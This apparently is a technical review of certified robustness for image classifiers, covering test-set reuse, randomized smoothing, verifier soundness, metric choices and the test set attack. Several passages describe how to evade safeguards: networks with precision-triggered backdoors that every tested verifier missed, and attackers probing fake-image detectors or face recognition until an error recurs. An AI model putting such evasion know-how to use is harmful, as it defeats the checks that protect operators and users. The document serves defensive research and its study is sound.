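Few benchmarks use such protections, yet researchers have found surprisingly little harm from reusing test sets. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues, cites studies that found little or no overfitting on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a question-answering benchmark, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. The review cautions that most of these studies concern classification, and that tasks with numerical answers may be more vulnerable to overfitting.

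Much of this evidence relies on new test sets, with the difficulties described above. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) avoids those difficulties by using only the original test images. The researchers shifted images by a few pixels to make a classifier fail, then reweighted the errors so that their average would still equal the ordinary error rate if the classifier were independent of the test set. A large discrepancy between the two would therefore suggest overfitting. For two well-known ImageNet networks, the method detected dependence on the training images but none on the test images. It may have missed a weak dependence, since tuning a design on test images affects a network much less than training on them does.

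Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new design clearly beats the previous best, they learn little from it. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce classifiers too similar for selection to exploit chance differences, though their data do not support one explanation over the other. Neither effect would necessarily protect a test set from an automated search that makes thousands of queries and uses every small change in the score, since such a search is closer to the majority-vote attack.

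### Certified scores from small test sets

Computing a certificate can take far longer than computing a prediction. Le and Cao allowed their verifier up to five minutes for each image and radius. At that limit, checking 10,000 images at one radius could take 35 days for a single network. Researchers therefore often certify only a few hundred images, and sampling error becomes much larger:

| Images tested | Share certified | Exact 95% interval |
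|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| 500 | 60% | 55.6% to 64.3% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 59.0% to 61.0% |

A lead of 3 points on 500 images could easily be due to chance. However, testing two methods on the same images allows a more precise comparison than these intervals suggest, because only the images on which the methods disagree affect the difference. Suppose one method leads by 4 points on 500 images. If it alone certifies 35 images and the other alone certifies 15, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts are 85 and 65, the lead is still 4 points but could well be due to chance. Readers can make this comparison only if researchers publish the result for each image.

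Testing more images does not remove the variation between training runs. Among Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, which had different random seeds, the standard deviation was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks differed by up to 83 points. When Le and Cao repeated the experiment on detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. They compare these figures with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2 to 10 points and were reported without confidence intervals.

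The comparison is a reason to report several seeds, but it does not show that the published gains are noise. Le and Cao used one small architecture and ordinary training, which is not designed to make networks easy to certify. The radius also matters, since the average certified share on MNIST fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. When the share falls this quickly, two networks can differ by about 30 points because one tolerates perturbations only 0.001 larger than the other. A network can also score badly because the verifier ran out of time, even if no adversarial example exists.

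Le and Cao also asked whether a network that did well on some images would do well on others. They split their 100 images into two halves and calculated the correlation between the ten networks' scores on each half. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST, depending on the radius, and between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars images. (These are the tabulated values; elsewhere the paper gives single figures of 0.963 and 0.455.)

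They conclude that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new data. The Mars result is weak evidence for this because, with only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Low correlations are also expected when networks differ little. At most radii, the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the random choice of 50 images can change a score by about 7 points. Both halves came from the first 100 images of the same test set, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a distribution shift.

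Training networks from different random seeds and picking the one with the best certified score also reuses the test set. With 100 images, picking the best of ten networks raises the allowance for sampling error from 12 percentage points to 16. A developer can avoid the increase by choosing the network on one set of images and certifying it on another, but this takes more verification time.

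## What a robustness certificate proves about one input

A certified score is an average over test images, but each certificate is a separate proof about one input. Researchers produce these proofs in three main ways: adding random noise to the input, building networks whose outputs change only slowly, and calculating the range of outputs a network can produce.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy copy. Suppose f gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same label to every point closer to x than

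R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. The radius is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The proof looks for the worst case. Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, which can carry some of them into regions where f gives a different label. Among all classifiers with the same p, the move does most damage to one with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. For that classifier, the probability of the winning label falls from p to

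Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

In the example, a move of 1 lowers the probability from 99% to about 63%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where g's label can change. For every other f with the same p, the probability after a move of the same size is at least as high, so the radius is valid for any f, including a neural network too large to analyse.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first ran f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f gave that label. The exact binomial method used earlier for test sets turns this count into a lower bound on p, with a chance α that the bound is wrong. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.990 and the radius is again 1.16. The second set must be fresh for the same reason that a test set must not influence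 the classifier. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ would take 24 million.

The nearest input that gets a different label is often farther away than R, because R is calculated for a worst case that real networks rarely match. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images they tried and within 2R for 53%.

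The certificate also applies to g itself, which a program can only approximate by sampling. The program takes a vote over a limited number of copies and abstains if the result is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's label, but may be able to make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The scores have Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the list of scores, treated as a vector, by more than L × r. If the highest score leads the second highest by a margin m, the label cannot change within a distance of

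R = m / (√2 × L).

The √2 accounts for the highest score falling while another rises. If the top two scores are 2.3 and 0.9 and L = 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99. The calculation runs the network once and uses no random sampling, so there is no α.

A useful value of L is hard to find. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. For an ordinarily trained network, the product is usually far too large. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is 1,024, even if the layers never all double the same distance. The radius in the example would shrink to about 0.001. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not help, because L would grow by the same factor as the margin.

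Designers therefore control L from the start. They typically build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then train the network to produce large margins. Certificates then take very little computation, but only for networks designed this way.

### Bound propagation

Verification tools can analyse networks that were not designed for certification. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input coordinate can take and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer.

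Take a tiny network with one input number x and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x).

Suppose the predicted label leads its only rival by a margin of 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5, and the label stays the same as long as the margin is positive. To certify a radius of 1, a verifier has to cover every x from −1 to 1. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1 over those inputs, so interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that the label is stable. The true minimum is 0.5, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and are never positive at the same time. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

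Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each neuron with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which certifies the input.

Straight-line bounds also become too loose in larger networks. A loose bound can fail to certify a robust input but can never certify one that is not robust, as Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. So a failed attempt is no evidence that an adversarial example exists, and one verifier's success is enough to certify the input. Maleki and colleagues therefore save time by trying a fast verifier first and a slower one only when the fast one fails. For one MNIST network, this cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. It also raised the share of certified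 inputs from 22% to 36%, because the slower verifier often failed to reach a solution when used alone.

### Complete verification

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves that the label is stable or finds a counterexample. Neurons like h₁ and h₂, known as ReLUs, are either "off" (output 0) or "on" (output equal to their input). Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But if k neurons could be in either state, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, which can be too many to check.

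Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that helps explain why. Its networks are built from 3-SAT problems, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each input coordinate represents one of these values and can range from 0 to 1. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half detects coordinates that are not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if the logical problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

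Branch-and-bound makes complete verification practical for many networks. When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. In the two-neuron example, it could split the inputs into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. When x ≥ 0, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so even plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.5. The same bound holds when x ≤ 0 by symmetry. Together, the two cases prove that the margin is positive over the whole input range, which a single interval calculation could not do.

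On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the undecided parts until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The number of parts can still grow exponentially, so users set a time limit and treat unresolved inputs as uncertified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

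### Why the input distribution does not matter

These proofs use p, the score margin, the Lipschitz constant and the ranges of the neurons, all of which depend only on the classifier and the input x. A certificate is therefore a pointwise guarantee, and it stays true when the mix of inputs changes, as in the two-group example. A user can also try to certify an input from a new source, although the attempt may fail or give a small radius.

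In smoothing, α limits the probability that the certificate is wrong because of the random noise the method draws. The binomial calculation is the same as for a test set, and it also requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. With a test set, we have to assume that the data meet these conditions, whereas the smoothing program meets them by drawing noise independently from a known Gaussian, provided that its random number generator works properly.

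The chance of error adds up over many inputs. With α = 0.001, a user who certifies 10,000 inputs should expect up to 10 false certificates. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are valid, the user could apply the union bound and set α to one in ten million. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, the smaller α lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, because no change to the input can alter its answer. A complete verifier would therefore certify every image at every radius, even though the classifier is wrong about every image that is not a cat. The mislabelled inputs in group B can likewise have valid certificates.

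In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes certificates much less useful for security than their name suggests. For example, suppose a random classifier returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 on every input. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each input at a radius of about 0.34, regardless of whether its label was correct. They also point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, which is not necessarily an adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the input and changed its label, that nearest input may be the harmless original.

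Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until the classifier labels it "speed limit". If most noisy copies of the altered photograph also get that label, smoothing will certify the wrong answer. The operator sees only the altered photograph and its certificate. Inputs that an attacker has pushed just across a decision boundary may tend to have small certified radii, but Cullen and colleagues stress that this is an unproven rule of thumb.

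Defenders of certification can reply that it was only ever a claim about stability under a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker can change. The technical literature supports them. Cohen and colleagues define certified robustness as a guarantee that the prediction is constant around an input. Certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is in use, and Brau and colleagues consider current methods far from this.

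An operator can sometimes learn more about an attack from a certificate than the stop-sign example suggests. Suppose an operator receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5 and knows that no attacker could have moved it by more than 0.5. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so any alteration did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant when the attacker's limit is known. In the stop-sign case, the attacker must have moved the photograph at least as far as the certified radius of the altered version. The certificate therefore rules out successful attacks smaller than that radius, but not larger ones or an ordinary mistake by the model.

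The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether users will understand these conditions. Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that calling certificates a guarantee may lead users to neglect other precautions, which they call security theatre. They do not report evidence on how users interpret certificates. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search for adversarial examples, and recommend sharing them only with people who have trusted access to the model.

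The threat model also has to match the changes an attacker can make. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 coordinates. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 allows each to move by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by much more than this, so a certificate for small Euclidean distances is unlikely to cover it.

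### Rounding errors and software bugs

The proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of additions can also change a result, and that order may depend on the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together. So a certificate that is correct for the mathematical network can be false for the program that people use.

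Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. They gave an MNIST classifier extra neurons that detect the precision of the arithmetic and switch the labels accordingly. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested failed to detect a backdoor of this kind. Another network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor and software. The verifiers detected this one, but all missed a variant that responds to less common orders of addition. None of the eight computing environments in the experiment triggered that variant.

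These networks were designed to deceive, so they give little evidence of how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks, but they show that a certificate cannot protect a user from a malicious supplier if the verifier ignores how the network will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that researchers have to analyse the code that implements the network to find out whether small rounding errors can grow into larger vulnerabilities. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation would be sound for a deployed program if it followed that program's exact precision, rounding and order of operations. This is feasible only if the program performs its operations in the same order every time.

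Rounding has also complicated the verification competition. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. They therefore counted each tool's errors in two ways, first requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool (2025 main track) | Incorrect results, exact check | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
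|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The second column of errors can include correct proofs. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so a counterexample to the relaxed property can appear to contradict a correct proof of the original one. SobolBox is a special case because it relies on sampling, and its developers describe its positive results as unsound. For 2026, the organisers decided that counterexamples that work only within a tolerance would no longer count against a tool that proved the property. Under the new rule, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT had 94, although these totals also include cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample.

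Ordinary programming errors can be more serious than rounding. They are hard to find because verifiers are usually checked by comparing them with each other, which reveals nothing if none can find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks for *SoundnessBench*, planting 206 counterexamples in them. The networks were robust almost everywhere else, and strong attacks found none of the counterexamples. A verifier that certified an input with a planted counterexample had to be wrong.

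Three leading verifiers made such errors. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly certified all nine inputs that had a planted counterexample. The two tools shared a software library that mishandled one type of layer, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues reported it. The third verifier, a 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly certified 29 of 30 such inputs across three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. Some newer verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

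## Certified accuracy and attackers who choose the input

Researchers compare robust classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. This score applies to an attacker who can alter inputs but cannot choose which inputs to start from. Many attackers can choose, and a higher score may only mean that they have to search longer for a starting input that works.

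### What certified accuracy measures

Write R(x) for the radius that a method certifies at x. The certified accuracy of a classifier g at radius r is

CA(r) = P[ g(x) = y and R(x) ≥ r ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

Researchers estimate this probability as the share of test examples that meet both conditions. This share is a lower bound on the robust accuracy at r, sometimes a very loose one. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks that change each colour value by up to 2/255. The network withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.4% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a second network to imitate the first while keeping its interval bounds tight. It withstood the attacks on 68.4% of images, and the verifier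 certified 65.1%. The second network's robust accuracy on these images must therefore lie between 65.1% and 68.4%, whereas the proofs for the first network rule out almost nothing between zero and 72.4%.

Certified accuracy, like the training objective of Mądry and colleagues, takes the worst case over perturbations but an average over starting inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls such measures "expectimax" and points out that they are not truly worst-case, because the starting input is drawn at random. If the attacker chose it, the average would become a minimum, and the score would be 1 if every possible input passed and 0 if any failed.

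### The best current scores

A certified accuracy means little without its radius and distance measure. Euclidean distance (ℓ2) combines the changes to all colour values, while maximum distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one of them. For Euclidean distance, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the leading methods.

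In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the earlier ImageNet networks in their comparison. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used smoothing with an extra step: an image-generating model removes most of the noise from each copy before the classifier processes it. The shift in their title is the difference between clean images and these denoised ones. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns it handled worst.

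| Benchmark and source | Distance | Radius | Certified accuracy | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | Euclidean | 0.14; 0.28; 0.42 | 81.7%; 68.6%; 55.8% | Not stated |
| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Euclidean | 0.25; 0.5; 0.75; 1 | 69.6%; 62.8%; 54.6%; 46.6% | 500 |
| CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues | Maximum | 2/255; 8/255 | 65.1%; 35.8% | Validation set |
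| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | Euclidean | 0.14; 1 | 41.2%; 22.4% | Not stated |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Euclidean | 0.5; 1; 1.5; 2; 2.5; 3 | 74%; 64%; 56%; 40%; 38%; 29% | 100 |

Two older methods still lead at some radii. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, a 2019 smoothing method has certified accuracies of 74.9% and 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii 0.25 and 0.5. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network, at 40.4% for a maximum change of 8/255.

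Maximum distance and Euclidean distance cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43. A maximum-distance certificate at 2/255 covers that change, but it does not cover a change of 3/255 to a single value, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.01.

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing has nearly three times the certified accuracy of the Lipschitz-bounded network, but it uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as the rounding throughout the process. The smoothing result is also uncertain, since 64 successes in 100 images give a 95% interval of 54% to 73%. Samples are this small because certification is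 slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

*RRISE* proposes reducing computation by training a network to predict the smoothed probabilities and using a set of calibration examples to determine how far to trust the predictions. However, this makes the certificate depend on the input distribution again, because the calibration is valid only for inputs that resemble the calibration examples.

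A row of scores may also describe more than one classifier. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii 0.14 and 1, which classify 57% and 41% of unaltered images correctly. In the smoothing row for ImageNet, the results up to radius 1.5 come from noise with σ = 0.5. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, smoothing at that noise level cannot certify a radius beyond about 1.6, so the larger radii need σ = 1, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 79% to 68%. A user has to choose one noise level and accept the accuracy it gives at every radius.

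*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each input. One smoothed classifier picks the level and certifies that the choice is constant near the input. A second smoothed classifier then predicts the label using that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add. On ImageNet, this method improved certified accuracy by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, using about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

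### What an operator can check without labels

Certified accuracy is the product of two quantities:

CA(r) = P[ R(x) ≥ r ] × P[ g(x) = y, given that R(x) ≥ r ].

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that receive a certificate multiplied by the share of certified predictions that are correct. An operator can measure the first share on real inputs without labels, and the earlier test-set bounds apply to it if the inputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution. Measuring the second share requires correct labels, so an operator without them must rely on the figure from the test set. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports, for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the share with any positive radius in one column and the shares that are also correct in others.

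In the two-group example, the classifier is correct and certified on 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose it also certifies wrong labels for 0.5% of A and 30% of B. On the test distribution it then certifies 70.3% of inputs, and 98.4% of those certified predictions are correct. An operator who applies the 98.4% to other mixes gets these results:

| Mix of inputs | Share certified | Estimated certified accuracy | True certified accuracy |
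|---|---|---|---|
| 98% A, 2% B | 70.3% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Half A, half B | 65.3% | 64.2% | 50% |
| B alone | 60% | 59.1% | 30% |

The share of inputs certified falls only slightly as B becomes more common, so it is a weak sign that certified accuracy has dropped. Certified accuracy cannot exceed this share, so if only 40% of deployment inputs receive a certificate, an operator knows that a published score of 69% no longer applies. But if 70% receive one, certified accuracy could be anything from 0% to 70%.

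Attackers can also lower the number of inputs counted as certified. Under smoothing, moving an input by 0.5 can reduce its certified radius by as much as 0.5. An attack might therefore shrink an input's radius from 0.8 to 0.3, and an operator who requires 0.5 would count the input as uncertified even though its label has not changed.

### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise the whole curve of certified accuracies with one number. The average certified radius (ACR) is

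ACR = E[ R(x) if g(x) = y, and 0 otherwise ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the graph of CA(r). Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it. They reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised their models and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based that claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

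They prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR. All noisy copies of every input get that label, so the certified radius is limited only by the number of copies. In their example, two labels are equally common and σ = 1, so the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs. A competing classifier correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version is correct on every input.

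| Noisy copies per input | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, and the constant classifier has the higher ACR whenever there are more than 200 copies. With 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

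The same distortion affects realistic classifiers. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an input gets the correct label. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average radius as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another input, which would correct a wrong prediction. Inputs with p below one half add nothing, so a developer can let p fall further on them without lowering the average.

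Sun and colleagues tested whether neglecting hard inputs would be enough to reach a leading score. They first trained a network on noisy images in the usual way. After a set number of passes through the data, they discarded every training image whose p was below a threshold. From then on they showed the network images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that would still make it fail on them. The resulting networks had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. These are the results for σ = 1:

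| Training method | ACR | CA(0) | CA(0.5) | CA(1) | CA(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy images | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Best earlier method | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Discarding hard images without the other two changes raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.665. On ImageNet, the full method achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods made over ordinary noisy training.

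Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real. Someone who expects perturbations of size 2 should prefer a certified accuracy of 20.6% to one of 6.0%. But the gains come with more misclassified unaltered images, which ACR does not show. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting certified accuracy at several fixed radii, or the full distribution of p across test inputs. ACR remains in use, and Hedayatnia and colleagues present a record ACR as one of their main results.

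Fixed radii remove the extra credit for very large certificates, since each input either passes or fails, but a developer can still trade one group's accuracy for another's. In the two-group example, group B contributes only 0.6 points to the certified accuracy of 69.2%. A developer could let B's certified accuracy fall to zero and keep the same published score by raising A's from 70% to 70.6%. On an equal mix of A and B, however, certified accuracy would fall from 50% to 35.3%. Any average over one distribution permits this trade, because it weights each group by its share of that distribution.

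### The test set attack

Group B is also where an attacker would look. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and co-authors described a simple method called the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed examples until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that example repeatedly.

Goodfellow worked out how well this does. If the error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. Out of m queries, the share that produce errors is then about

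(m − 1/r) / m.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, an attacker needs about 50 tries on average to find an input that the classifier gets wrong, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 149 tries. An attacker with 10,000 queries who finds a mistake after 50 can submit the same input for the remaining 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5%.

The measured 2% was correct for independent draws from the test distribution. In a 2018 talk, Goodfellow noted that attackers can violate both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. Sending unusual inputs changes the distribution, and repeating an input breaks independence. Robustness research has concentrated on unusual inputs, and certificates limit what an attacker gains by altering an input but not by repeating one.

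Certified accuracy therefore affects only how long the attacker must search for a first mistake, after which the certificates on the other images no longer matter. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues mislabels 7.3% of unaltered images, so finding a mistake takes about 14 tries on average. If the attacker may also move each image by up to 0.14, certificates protect 81.7% of the starting images, so at most 18.3% are vulnerable and the search takes at least 5.5 tries on average. If the network had no robustness, one try might be enough.

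A certificate can even help the attacker. If an image is misclassified with a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance of it is certain to get the same wrong label, so the attacker can use any of them.

### When the attack is practical

The attack works only if the attacker can make many attempts with little effort or risk, the model's errors recur, and the attacker does not mind which input the model misclassifies. Goodfellow gives an example in which the first and last conditions are in doubt. Suppose a guard at a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face-recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people with access. An intruder wears glasses with a printed pattern designed to fool the system. Each failed attempt risks arrest, so the intruder cannot keep trying. The average success rate of such glasses across faces is a useful measure here, because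 a low rate deters attempts.

The protection weakens if the intruder's organisation can buy the same system, or build a similar one, and search in private. Even then, a low average rate has some value, because the organisation has to find someone whose face works with the glasses and who can also carry out the mission.

A detector of fake images is much easier to attack. Goodfellow supposes that it is 99% accurate on a collection of real and generated images. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. If it misses 1% of fakes, finding one that passes takes about 100 uploads. Many different pictures would serve the purpose, so the attacker can widely spread whichever one passes. Passing the detector would make that image more credible than if no detector existed.

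Attackers who need one particular wrong label need more tries. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance that a try succeeds by dividing the error rate by the number of labels. With a 2% error rate, an attacker would need about 500 tries if there are ten labels and 50,000 if there are a thousand. The true number depends on the label, since classifiers confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries.

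Randomness in the classifier makes errors only somewhat less repeatable. If a random classifier's most likely label for some input is wrong, it errs on that input more than half the time, and the attacker can find the input by tracking success rates. Smoothing gives even less protection because it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. If 99% of an image's noisy copies get the wrong label, the vote will be wrong practically every time.

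### Proposed defences and their limits

Gilmer and co-authors recommended reducing the error rate on ordinary inputs and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. This lengthens an attacker's search for an error, but the required error rates are very low. To keep errors under attack to 5% of 10,000 queries, the search must take 9,500 tries, so the error rate must be about one in 9,500. By the zero-failure rule, a developer would need about 28,500 test images with no errors to show this at 95% confidence. For a million queries, both requirements are 100 times as strict. Goodfellow doubts that such rates are possible for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier.

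Abstention also lengthens the attacker's search if the classifier refuses many of the inputs it would get wrong. Suppose the classifier in the two-group example answers only when it can certify its prediction at radius 0.5. Its wrong answers then fall from 1.78% of the test distribution to 1.09%, so the attacker needs an average of 92 tries instead of 56 to find one. However, the classifier also refuses almost 30% of ordinary inputs. As long as it still gets some inputs wrong, the attacker can find one and use it repeatedly.

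Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model will fail against a patient attacker, and proposes models that keep changing while in use. The simplest version stores every input and abstains when one is repeated. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input the model got wrong, and the error rate under attack is no higher than the ordinary error rate. The drawback is that the model also abstains when legitimate users send identical inputs, such as when two people check the same email for spam.

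Goodfellow offers this only as a toy example, and an attacker can get around it by adding a little noise to each copy. The defender could also refuse inputs that are similar to earlier ones. If the classifier certified the mistake, every variant within the certified radius is sure to work, so the defender would have to refuse every input within that radius to block them all. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid repetition by collecting 10,000 different mistakes in advance. At a 2% error rate, this takes about 500,000 labelled images, and the attack then succeeds on every query.

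Limiting the number of queries per user would slow an attacker who searches for misclassified inputs on the live system, but not one who searches on a private copy. The defender could also request correct labels for suspicious inputs and use them to repair the model. Goodfellow expects that a successful defence will have to combine several such measures.

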